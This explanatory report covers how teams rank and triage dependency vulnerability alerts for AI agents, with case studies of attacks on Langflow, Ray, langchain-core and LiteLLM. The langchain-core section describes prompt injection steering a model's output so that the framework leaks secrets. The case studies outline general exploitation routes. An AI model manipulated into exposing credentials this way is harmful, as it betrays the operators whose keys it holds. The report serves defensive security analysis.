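The last step can take the longest. Version 4.2 of glyphset fixes the font flaw, but the agent gets glyphset through pagereader. If pagereader doesn't yet accept 4.2, the developer has to wait for a new release of pagereader or force the upgrade and risk breaking it. Meanwhile, the developer can mitigate the flaw by stripping fonts from incoming invoices or by running the agent on a read-only disk. Accepting the risk means leaving the flaw in place, ideally with a written reason and a date to review it.

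### One alert under four ranking rules

An attacker can exploit only one of the invoice agent's three flaws, the one in Glyphset. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.5, so a team that fixes only flaws scored 7.0 or higher would skip it. Its EPSS score of 0.2% is far below any common cut-off, and it isn't on the KEV list.

Many security writers want teams to look beyond such scores. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that teams also need to know how exposed a system is and what the business would lose. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

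- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has someone at least published exploit code?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
- How badly would an attack harm the organisation's work and the public?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes, from least to most urgent: Track, Track\*, Attend and Act. Nobody is exploiting the glyphset flaw, an attacker must first find the accounts team's address, and a successful attack gives only partial control. The outcome is therefore Track, which means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle.

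| Rule | formfill | netcall | glyphset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | Fix | Fix | Skip |
| EPSS of 10% or more | Fix | Skip | Skip |
| On the KEV list | Fix | Skip | Skip |
| SSVC, moderate harm | Act | Track | Track |
| Exploitable in this agent | No | No | Yes |

All four rules rank formfill first, although the agent never loads it. The example is extreme, but CVSS also did slightly worse than chance in CAPE's ranking test on real projects. If the team filters before it ranks, formfill and netcall drop out and only the glyphset alert remains, whatever its score.

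SSVC depends on the analyst's judgment, which makes it more flexible than a cut-off but means two analysts can reach different outcomes for the same flaw. An analyst who thinks attackers could automatically mail crafted invoices to thousands of companies, and who considers the agent vital, would get Attend instead.

Checking whether exploit code has been published is also harder than it looks. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups in 2026 by mid-August. Fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent flaws, and VulnCheck most often rejects GitHub repositories because they contain no exploit code. A tool that counts repositories mentioning a CVE would therefore overstate the danger.

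Teams that use a CVSS cut-off now also have to decide what their scanner should do with flaws that have no score, because NIST no longer tries to score every CVE. Skipping these flaws could hide a serious one, while treating them as critical would bring back many of the alerts that the cut-off was meant to remove.

### What a VEX statement adds

Once someone has established that formfill can't harm the invoice agent, they can share that finding in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. The statement names a product, a flaw and one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status also needs a reason, for example that the product never runs the vulnerable code. A customer's scanner can read the statement and suppress the alert, so a hundred customers don't each have to repeat the half-hour check.

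The maker of the product normally has to write the statement, because the answer depends on how the product uses the package. Formfill's maintainers can't write it because they don't know who calls their code. Loomkit's maintainers can't honestly declare loomkit "not affected" either, because some users open its dashboard. Only the invoice agent's developer can declare the agent "not affected", and that declaration holds only while the dashboard stays off.

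Podder and colleagues point out that a producer's VEX statement doesn't account for how each customer deploys the product. A mistaken "not affected" also does more damage than a mistake inside one team, because it suppresses the alert for every customer who trusts it.

It's hard to tell how common VEX statements are. Podder and colleagues write that fewer than 5% of advisories carry one, but their source is the KEV catalogue, which lists exploited flaws and doesn't track VEX statements. The effort of writing them is probably one reason they are rare. Language models could reduce that effort, but their errors on VEX-Bench suggest that a person should check any "not affected" before it goes to customers.

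### What security teams report

Surveys are the usual evidence that teams can't keep up, and three of them show how much the figures depend on the respondents and the questions. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) covers AI's effect on security work. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a poll by Filigran, which sells threat-intelligence software. Podder and colleagues cite a survey of 600 professionals that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran for the security company Balbix.

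| | Linux Foundation | Filigran | Ponemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Summer 2026 | June 2026 | By February 2019 |
| Respondents | 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects | 168 security leaders at a trade show | More than 600 security professionals |
| Sponsors | OpenSSF, LF AI & Data, ActiveState | Filigran | Balbix |
| Finding on alerts | False positives from scanners add 30% to workloads | 26% name false positives and low-priority alerts as their biggest waste of time | 63% can't respond to alerts |

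Podder and colleagues (2026) date the Ponemon survey to 2020, but Alsop (2019), in *Only a third of organisations confident of avoiding a data breach*, had already reported its results on 15 February 2019, years before AI agents existed in their current form. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Ponemon Study*, the respondents came from more than 15 industries, and 72% worked at companies with more than 1,000 people, so the results mostly reflect larger companies.

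The wording is also vague. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two in Three Orgs Not Convinced They Can Avoid a Breach* describes the 63% as "not able to respond to alerts", while Podder and colleagues write that this group can't act on the volume of alerts. Either phrase could describe a team that answers 90% of its alerts or one that answers 10%.

Filigran asked 168 security leaders what wastes the most time. Of these, 26% chose false positives and low-priority alerts, and 25% chose checking whether risks are real. These are nearly the same task, so about half named some form of triage. Another 13% named waiting for other teams to act, which is the fourth step of the routine. But security leaders deal with many kinds of alert, including warnings of intruders on a network, and Filigran didn't ask about dependency alerts separately. The sample is also too small for a one-point gap between two answers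 to be meaningful.

Only 19% of these respondents completely trusted threat intelligence to tell them what to fix first, and 8% would let AI make security decisions without human approval. Filigran's products help companies prioritise threats, so the company has an interest in showing that prioritising is a problem and that people distrust existing solutions.

The Linux Foundation survey comes closest to covering dependency alerts. It recruited at least partly through an open invitation, the Linux Foundation's *AI Security Survey* (2026), so people who already cared about the subject were more likely to answer. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) gives some of the results. Of the practitioners, 83% were concerned about the extra maintenance that frequent updates cause, and 44% felt prepared for it. When asked why fixes are delayed, 28% cited the risk of breaking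 something and 22% cited a lack of time.

Only 30% of teams had a dedicated security team or role for AI threats. Of these, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. Together, these figures suggest that about 29% of all the teams do so. The gap between the two groups is probably too large to be chance, but the role may not be the cause, since organisations that can afford it may also have more people to install updates. The Linux Foundation's researchers describe a similar link between roles and preparedness as a correlation.

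Abby Kearns, who wrote the article about these results, is chief executive of ActiveState, one of the sponsors. She recommends getting packages from a vetted source, which is what ActiveState sells. The advice may still be sound, and the finding about fear of breakage doesn't obviously favour any product. The 30% increase in workload is harder to use because it's unclear from the Linux Foundation's summary whether it was measured or estimated by the respondents.

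### What companies leave unpatched

Public code shows what companies do without relying on their survey answers. In *Measuring Enterprise Software Supply Chain Security using Public Repositories*, Kashchuk and Moore (2025) looked for GitHub accounts belonging to the Forbes Global 2000, the world's largest listed companies. They found 275 accounts and downloaded all 34,368 public repositories in them. They then listed the packages with Syft and checked them for known vulnerabilities with Grype.

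Of 3,791,834 package uses, 444,439 (11.7%) had a known flaw. The flawed packages were in 9,426 repositories (27%). The Log4j flaw lets attackers run code through a Java logging library. A paper published almost four years after its discovery reported that 43 companies still had repositories containing it.

As the researchers acknowledge, these results show only whether a repository contained a flawed package, not whether it called the vulnerable code. A flaw in semver was in 805 repositories, and one in lodash's `template` function was in 517. Both are rated "high" severity, but in Pu and colleagues' npm count, about half of semver's direct dependents called the vulnerable code and hardly any of lodash's did. The patching record looks equally bad for both flaws, but if company code is at all similar, ignoring the lodash alert was usually harmless and ignoring the semver alert often wasn't.

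Public repositories are also a poor sample of what companies run. Many firms publish code to look open or innovative and then abandon it. Ten firms own half of the repositories, so the overall figures mostly reflect a few technology companies.

Kashchuk and Moore expected neglected projects to be worse, but found flawed packages in 31% of active repositories and 27% of inactive ones. That comparison isn't reliable, because the paper's figures conflict. It reports flawed packages in 74% of Microsoft's active repositories and 68% of Alphabet's, which comes to more than 1,060 repositories, but its total for active repositories at all companies is 1,032. The true share for active repositories may well be much higher than 31%.

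Other records also suggest that many fixes are delayed. According to the security company Tenable, organisations fully fixed 38% of the flaws covered in Verizon's annual breach report in 2024 and a smaller share in 2025. Only nine of the 52 language-model repositories described earlier had ever merged a fix for a vulnerability.

### Update bots

An update bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, watches a project's dependencies and opens a pull request when one of them has a newer version. A developer only has to check that the tests pass and accept the change.

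Kashchuk and Moore cite a 2023 study by Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags, who analysed more than 50,000 GitHub repositories. Showing a banner about a vulnerable dependency increased manual patching by about 149%, and turning on automatic security updates added a further 32%. This is good evidence that alerts work in general, despite alert fatigue. The study doesn't show whether the extra patches fixed flaws that mattered, or whether the effect would last for a team that gets hundreds of alerts.

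Installing every update immediately is also risky. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* warns that teams that update within a day of a release may install malicious software, because attackers sometimes take over a package and publish a harmful version. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice the harmful version.

But waiting is risky when the update fixes a flaw that attackers can use. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, Pogorelec (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that teams have little time to install such fixes. A sensible compromise is to let routine updates wait but install a fix at once when the flaw is reachable. That requires the team to know which flaws are reachable, so better triage also makes updating safer.

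### Why AI frameworks fall behind

Developers who pin packages to avoid breaking changes collect more alerts as researchers find flaws in the old versions.

This can happen with the invoice agent, whose manifest rules out loomkit 3. Suppose formfill's maintainers fix the flaw only in formfill 4, which only loomkit 3 and later support. The developer can't install the fix without moving to loomkit 3 and rewriting whatever the new version breaks. Toolbridge is pinned at exactly 0.9.0, so it won't receive even a small fix until someone edits the manifest.

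Real frameworks have changed at a similar pace. LangChain released versions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in January, May and September 2024, and version 1.0 in October 2025. Version 0.3 also moved to a new major version of Pydantic, a library that checks data, so some applications had to update their own Pydantic code at the same time. A team that pinned LangChain in early 2024 would have had three sets of changes to work through by the end of 2025.

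A single framework can also have many flaws. In Kashchuk and Moore's scan, TensorFlow had more distinct security advisories than any other package, with 423 across 183 repositories and 41 organisations. Two variants of TensorFlow came next, with 418 and 399. All three are builds of the same software, so adding their figures would count most of the flaws three times. Django, a widely used web framework, had 118. As with OpenClaw, a high count may partly reflect thorough reporting.

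OpenClaw, an agent host, had 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, so a team that updated it once a month would have found about 80 new ones each time. Checking them at half an hour each would take a full working week, which is probably longer than testing and installing the new version. When a host gets new CVEs this quickly, frequent updates may therefore take less time than careful triage.

AI coding tools also add packages to projects that aren't about AI. In the Linux Foundation survey, 60% of respondents said the tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, and 16% said the opposite. Teams reviewed transitive dependencies only about half the time, although most flawed packages enter a project as transitive dependencies.

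### The load in 2026

Trackers differ slightly on how many CVEs 2026 has produced. KIberblick reports that by 14 November CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 and VulnCheck more than 100,000. Growth seems to have sped up in the autumn. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 in the first eight months. If it counts in the same way as CVE.ICU, about 40,000 more appeared in the next ten or eleven weeks, at more than double the earlier monthly rate.

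Open-source packages show the same trend over a longer period. Sonatype's *The AI-Era Software Assembly Line* finds that organisations are responding faster than ever but that the volume of new flaws is growing just as quickly, with advisories growing 4.17 times over 49 months. In the 947 commercial codebases that Black Duck (2026) analysed, the average number of flaws per codebase rose from 280 to 581 in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026). A few codebases with tens of thousands of flaws pull the average up, though the median rose too. Sonatype and Black Duck both sell tools for managing open-source packages.

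VulnCheck's share of exploited flaws has held steady at 1.4%, which amounted to 1,363 entries in its catalogue for 2026 by mid-November. Even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total does. The share is also not very precise. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate one because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the total even if software is no worse. Attackers may also not yet have exploited some flaws published in October or November.

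Flaws found with AI don't seem to be more dangerous on average than other flaws. About 1% of them had been exploited by July, according to VulnCheck research reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). The same caution about recent flaws applies here.

VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Rapid7's figure of 71% exploited within a week implies a median of less than seven days, so the two companies can't be measuring the same thing. VulnCheck's data probably includes more old flaws that attackers were slow to exploit. For triage, the early attacks matter more than the median, because a team that checks new alerts monthly will miss them.

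The maintainers who have to write the fixes are also under pressure. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern. Since 26 October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data, have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts on GitHub. More than 90% of the reports in recent years were below high severity. Publishing them lets more people help with fixes, but users may learn of a minor flaw before a fixed version exists.

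Fixes can lag far behind the discovery of flaws, as they have in Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which uses AI to look for flaws in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a November 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although many of the reports may be recent. VulnCheck attributes only 442 CVEs to Anthropic so far, about 0.5% of the year's total. Scanners can't raise an alert on a flaw until it appears in a database, so many of the alerts from this work probably haven't appeared yet.

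### Legal duties

A directive that CISA issued in June 2026 already requires US federal agencies to triage by risk. It sets deadlines using four factors, all of which closely resemble questions in SSVC except the system's exposure. Agencies may defer lower-risk flaws. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. The directive replaces two earlier ones, according to ExecutiveGov.

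The rules also affect some private companies. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). CISA urges everyone else to follow the same approach, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

The question about exposure can be misleading for an agent. The invoice agent may run on an internal machine that can't be reached from the internet, so a quick check would mark it as not exposed, even though it opens attachments from anyone who sends an email. Teams that use these questions should ask where an agent's input comes from as well as where the agent runs.

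The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by covering makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, manufacturers must keep a machine-readable SBOM, as Kashchuk and Moore note, and may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

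The act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could effectively use under practical operating conditions. This is close to the exploitability test and much stricter than a package version match, so a product with hundreds of alerts can still comply. But the manufacturer needs a reason to treat each known flaw as unexploitable, and a scanner's failure to find a path may be a weak reason if its call graph has gaps. VEX statements are an obvious way to record these reasons, though the act doesn't require them.

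## Reported attacks on AI frameworks

Reports of real attacks show what attackers do, which Ji and colleagues' tests can't, because the researchers triggered the flaws on purpose. The dates in these reports also show whether an alert would have come in time. The table covers four cases involving software that teams use to build or run AI applications.

| Software | Problem | A package advisory gave scanners something to match | First reported attack |
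|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Strangers could run code on the server | 7 April 2025 | By 5 May 2025 |
| Ray | Anyone who can connect can run commands | Probably 30 September 2025 | 5 September 2023 |
| langchain-core | Crafted data could expose passwords and keys | 23 December 2025 | None known on 24 December 2025 |
| LiteLLM | Attackers published two malicious releases | 24 March 2026, 16:15 UTC | 24 March 2026, 10:39 UTC |

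### Langflow's open door

Langflow is an open-source web application in which people build agents by connecting boxes on a screen. They can edit the Python code behind each box, and the server checks whether the edited code is valid. It checked functions by having Python define them. Defining a function doesn't run the function itself, but it does run some expressions attached to the definition, and an attacker can hide commands there.

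Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, explains that this feature never required a login, even on servers whose owners had enabled logins. Sunkavally works for Horizon3, the security company that found the flaw, and reported it to the project on 22 February 2025. The developers merged a fix on 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March.

The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, became public on 7 April, and GCVE's *PYSEC-2025-36* (2025) shows that an advisory for Python packages appeared the same day. For about a month before that, anyone reading Langflow's public code could have noticed the fix, but scanners had no advisory to match. Teams that relied on scanners had two days to update before someone published working exploit code.

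With a CVSS score of 9.8, the flaw would have ranked near the top for any team that sorts by severity. CISA added it to the KEV list on 5 May, according to MITRE's CVE record, so a team that waited for that listing would have lost another four weeks. Trend Micro later described a campaign that used the flaw to install malware called Flodrix on Langflow servers. Attackers mainly use Flodrix to flood other systems with traffic, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow*.

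A scanner would have raised an alert only if someone had run it on the Langflow installation. Langflow usually runs as a separate server, so a scan of an agent's lock file wouldn't list it. Sunkavally counted more than 500 Langflow servers open to the internet and warned that a single unofficial deployment could lead to a breach.

Reachability analysis would have added little, because the path to the flaw is the same on every Langflow server. It was more useful to know who could connect to the server. A tool that treats every address the server answers as an entry point would have found the path easily, but one that searched from the program's main function might have missed it, as in the earlier Struts example.

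Teams also had less useful alerts to deal with. Sunkavally lists four earlier Langflow CVEs that look questionable because they seem to require that the attacker already has a login or that the owner has switched logins off, and Langflow lets logged-in users run code by design. A team that had examined those four and found nothing new might well have taken longer to respond to the fifth.

Attackers moved faster on a second Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, which can be exploited without logging in. They began trying it in March 2026, about 20 hours after its advisory appeared. Within 48 hours, the security company Sysdig had recorded attempts on its decoy servers from six internet addresses, four of which probably belonged to one operator. CISA added the flaw to the KEV list on 25 March, a week after the first attempts, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours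 added to CISA list*. The attempts on decoys show that someone was looking for victims, but not how many they found.

### Ray and the disputed CVE

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. It accepts jobs over the network, and a job can run any command. In late 2023, outside researchers reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. One of them, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray runs jobs for anyone who can connect to it, without checking who they are.

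Anyscale fixed the other four flaws in version 2.8.1 but disputed CVE-2023-48022. Ray's documentation tells users to run it only inside a protected network, so Anyscale considered the missing check a design choice. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still carries the label "Disputed", which means that the CVE programme takes no side.

The dispute affected what scanners reported. Oligo Security, which investigated attacks on Ray in 2024, found that the OSV database didn't contain the flaw and that many scanners ignored disputed CVEs. A scan of a Ray installation could therefore miss the flaw even though its severity score was 9.8.

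The OSV database now lists the flaw as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023). The entry is dated 28 November 2023, but GitHub, which supplied it, didn't review it until 30 September 2025. Scanners that rely on this data probably had no entry to match for those 22 months. GitLab also lists the flaw in the database its own scanner uses.

Oligo found that attackers had opened a remote-control session on a Ray cluster as early as 5 September 2023, before the CVE was public. It also found hundreds of compromised clusters, many of them mining cryptocurrency for the attackers. Some machines exposed database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and Stripe, and job histories showed that attackers had copied password files.

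Oligo's estimate of "almost a billion USD" is the value of the machines and computing power that attackers might have compromised, not the victims' losses. Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. That is weak evidence against Oligo's findings, since many victims may not have noticed an attack or may have had no reason to tell Anyscale.

Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes a later campaign that turned compromised clusters into a self-spreading botnet, and puts the number of exposed Ray servers at over 230,000. That figure counts servers that attackers could try to reach, not servers they compromised.

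Reachability analysis doesn't suit this problem. It searches for a vulnerable function, but Ray's job feature works as its developers intended. An import-level check would flag any application that uses Ray, whether or not outsiders could connect to the cluster. A function-level search would start from the application's code, but attackers bypass that code and send jobs straight to Ray.

Whether a Ray cluster is exploitable depends only on its network settings, and some users got these wrong by following instructions. Oligo found that Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged people to expose the dashboard, which also accepts jobs, on every network interface. Industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know the dashboard accepted jobs.

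Updating can still clear the alert without removing the danger. OSV lists 2.49.2 as the last affected version, but NVD's note implies that the option to require an access token first appeared in version 2.52.0. A scanner using the OSV entry would therefore not flag the releases in between, which apparently lack the option, or newer installations where the option is off.

### langchain-core and the twelve uses

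LangChain and many other agent frameworks rely on the langchain-core package. Security researcher Yarden Porat reported a flaw in it on 4 December 2025, according to *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* (Paganini, 2025). The project published the flaw as CVE-2025-68664 on 23 December, with a CVSS score of 9.3 and fixes in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

LangChain converts its objects to text to store or send them, and later rebuilds them from the text. It marks its own objects with a special key. Two functions, `dumps` and `dumpd`, didn't handle ordinary data that already contained this key, so an attacker's data could be rebuilt as a LangChain object.

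Until the fix, when LangChain rebuilt an object that stood for a secret, it by default filled in the value of an environment variable, a setting in which applications often keep passwords and keys. The most likely attack route is prompt injection, because an attacker who can influence a model's response can also influence some of the extra data fields that come with it.

Scanners could raise an alert immediately, because GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the flaw under langchain-core from 23 December. However, MITRE's CVE record (2025) gives the product as "langchain", which is also the name of a separate package. A scanner that relied on that name could flag the separate package and miss langchain-core, much as the Spring entry misled scanners at SAP.

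Unlike the Langflow alert, this one matters only to some users. The project's advisory, which Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* reproduces, lists twelve uses that make an application vulnerable. Nine do so only if the data is untrusted, such as documents from strangers. The advisory sets no such condition for the other three: a function that streams logs, a class that handles message history, and the first version of a function that streams events.

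The advisory makes it possible to work out how a call graph would probably treat different applications:

| What the application does | Vulnerable? | Likely function-level verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Streams events with version 1 | Yes | Reachable |
| Streams events with version 2 | No | Reachable |
| Loads untrusted data that another program saved | Yes | Unreachable, if the tool looks only for `dumps` and `dumpd` |
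| Never converts or rebuilds LangChain objects, even indirectly | No | Unreachable |

Version 1 and version 2 are two settings of the same function, so a call graph can't distinguish them. A constraint-based tool could, if the developer hard-coded the setting.

The third row shows the risk of checking for the wrong function. The bug was in `dumps` and `dumpd`, but the fix also tightened `load` and `loads`, which rebuild objects. An application that loads untrusted data doesn't have to call `dumps`, so a tool that searched only for the buggy functions would wrongly mark it as safe.

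Someone also has to judge whether the data is untrusted. For text from a language model, this depends on what the model read and how it responded, which is the question PRISM tries to answer. Checking all twelve uses could easily take longer than installing the fix. The fix changes some defaults, but according to the advisory, most users should not need to change their code.

It's unclear how many applications were vulnerable. Cyata, the security company that announced the discovery, calls the twelve uses "extremely common", although it has a reason to stress the importance of a flaw it found. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports about 847 million downloads of langchain-core, but that count includes repeated automatic installations and doesn't show which functions people use.

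MITRE's record includes a CISA assessment from 24 December 2025, a day after the flaw became public. CISA noted published demonstration code but no attacks, and rated the possible damage as partial, compared with total for Langflow. The assessment doesn't cover later attacks, and a theft might go unnoticed because applications routinely read their own environment variables.

### LiteLLM's malicious releases

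LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application use models from many providers through the same code. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC. Both searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable cause of the attack to Trivy, a scanner that finds dangerous packages. LiteLLM's developers ran it while building their software. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials they needed to publish a malicious package on PyPI.

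According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, including during installation, even if no program ever imports LiteLLM.

FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, discovered the attack when a mistake in the malware crashed one of its machines. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), an MCP plugin in Cursor, a code editor, had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, and the malware had then started copies of itself without end. A scan of the company's own product might not have covered a plugin in a developer's editor.

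Accounts of the scale differ:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |

The first row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI runs the registry and published its report more than a week after the attack, so its figures are probably the most reliable. Not every download produced a victim, because many copies of 1.82.7 would never have run the malicious code.

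Scanners that match versions against advisories could not have warned litellm users in time. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) appeared at 16:15 UTC, five and a half hours after the first upload and about three hours after PyPI says it blocked the releases. The entry has a malware identifier but no CVE number, so a tool that tracks only CVEs might never have raised an alert. The attack on Trivy did receive a CVE number and was added to the KEV list.

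A later scan would miss the compromise if the owner had already updated LiteLLM or rebuilt the machine, even though the attackers had the credentials. Datadog Security Labs advises teams to assume that all credentials on any machine that installed either bad version were stolen. Teams therefore need records of what they installed that day as well as a list of what they have now.

Reachability analysis could have led teams to ignore alerts about LiteLLM 1.82.8. If an application listed LiteLLM as a dependency but never imported it, an import-level tool would have correctly reported the package as unused, but the malware would still have run. Checking imports was more useful for 1.82.7, as long as the tool looked for the proxy module and not just the package.

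In the LiteLLM attack, version requirements mattered more than any analysis of the code. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Many applications that use those packages were still safe, because a lock file made before the attack would have kept them on an older version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version each time.

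The invoice agent's exact pin on toolbridge stops it from receiving fixes, but would also protect it from this type of attack. PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, which automates the earlier advice to wait a few days by having the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. That would have blocked both versions of LiteLLM. Dependabot skips the cooldown for security fixes by default.

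Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, was the first to confirm that the attack had affected it. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. That number is an estimate, and Mercor has some interest in being seen as one of many victims. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Nolan found it unclear how the group got it.

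In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, Hartman (2026) mentions a report that the intruders used a stolen login for Mercor's private network. That would fit malware built to steal credentials, though it doesn't prove that the login came from LiteLLM. Hartman also summarises an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that the attackers automatically tested stolen cloud keys and began exploring victims' accounts within 24 hours of confirming that the keys worked. A weekly review of alerts is far too slow for such an attack.

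### What the cases leave uncounted

These cases show that attacks on AI frameworks happen, but not how often. Estimating the risk of running Langflow, for example, requires knowing how many servers ran a vulnerable version, how many of those servers were attacked, and how many were broken into. Sunkavally's count of 500 exposed servers is only a starting point.

Dividing the published figures for Ray would not give a rate of successful attacks. Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters in 2024, while the 230,000 exposed servers belong to a later campaign, and one cluster contains many servers.

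Some attacks are also more likely to become public than others. Security companies investigate the attacks they can observe, and a dramatic discovery helps them sell their products. Victims often stay silent. When Mercor confirmed its breach, attackers had also claimed AstraZeneca and Databricks as victims, but neither company had confirmed a breach. The LiteLLM malware might have gone unnoticed for longer if it hadn't crashed a machine.

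Four cases also can't show what share of attacks begin without an alert. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 AI-related CVEs disclosed in 2025. If attackers exploited 1.4% of them, which is VulnCheck's figure for all CVEs, that would be about 30 flaws from that year alone. The share for AI software could be higher or lower, and a list of CVEs leaves out malicious releases like LiteLLM's.

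A scan of many companies avoids part of this problem because it starts from companies rather than attacks. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200 of them. Black Kite sells services that help companies judge their suppliers' security, so it benefits when suppliers look risky.

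The figure is also hard to apply to AI frameworks. External scans mainly cover the systems a company exposes to the internet, so they would miss most libraries inside an agent. They can pick up flaws unrelated to AI, such as one in a mail server. Finding an unpatched flaw doesn't show that anyone attacked it. In its own report on 2025, Black Kite (2026) judged that only 58 of more than 48,000 CVEs (about 0.1%) were a genuine threat to companies' supply chains.

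Orca Security, another vendor, examined the cloud systems of more than 1,200 organisations and found far more flaws. Among companies that run AI packages, 81% had at least one known vulnerability and 74.1% had a critical one, according to Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026). Tarre (2026), in *Most AI cloud vulnerabilities remain unpatched, Orca says*, notes that the 81% was up from 62% in an earlier report. The increase may be due to companies using more AI packages and researchers finding more flaws in them, rather than to companies becoming more careless.

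Orca's headline figure of 99.9% unpatched may overstate how often teams leave flaws unfixed. A scan finds flaws that are still present, so a flaw normally disappears from the results once a team fixes it. If Orca counted this way, nearly every fixable flaw in its data would be unpatched, even at a company that installs most fixes promptly. Its 81% figure doesn't have this problem, but it measures only whether flaws are present.
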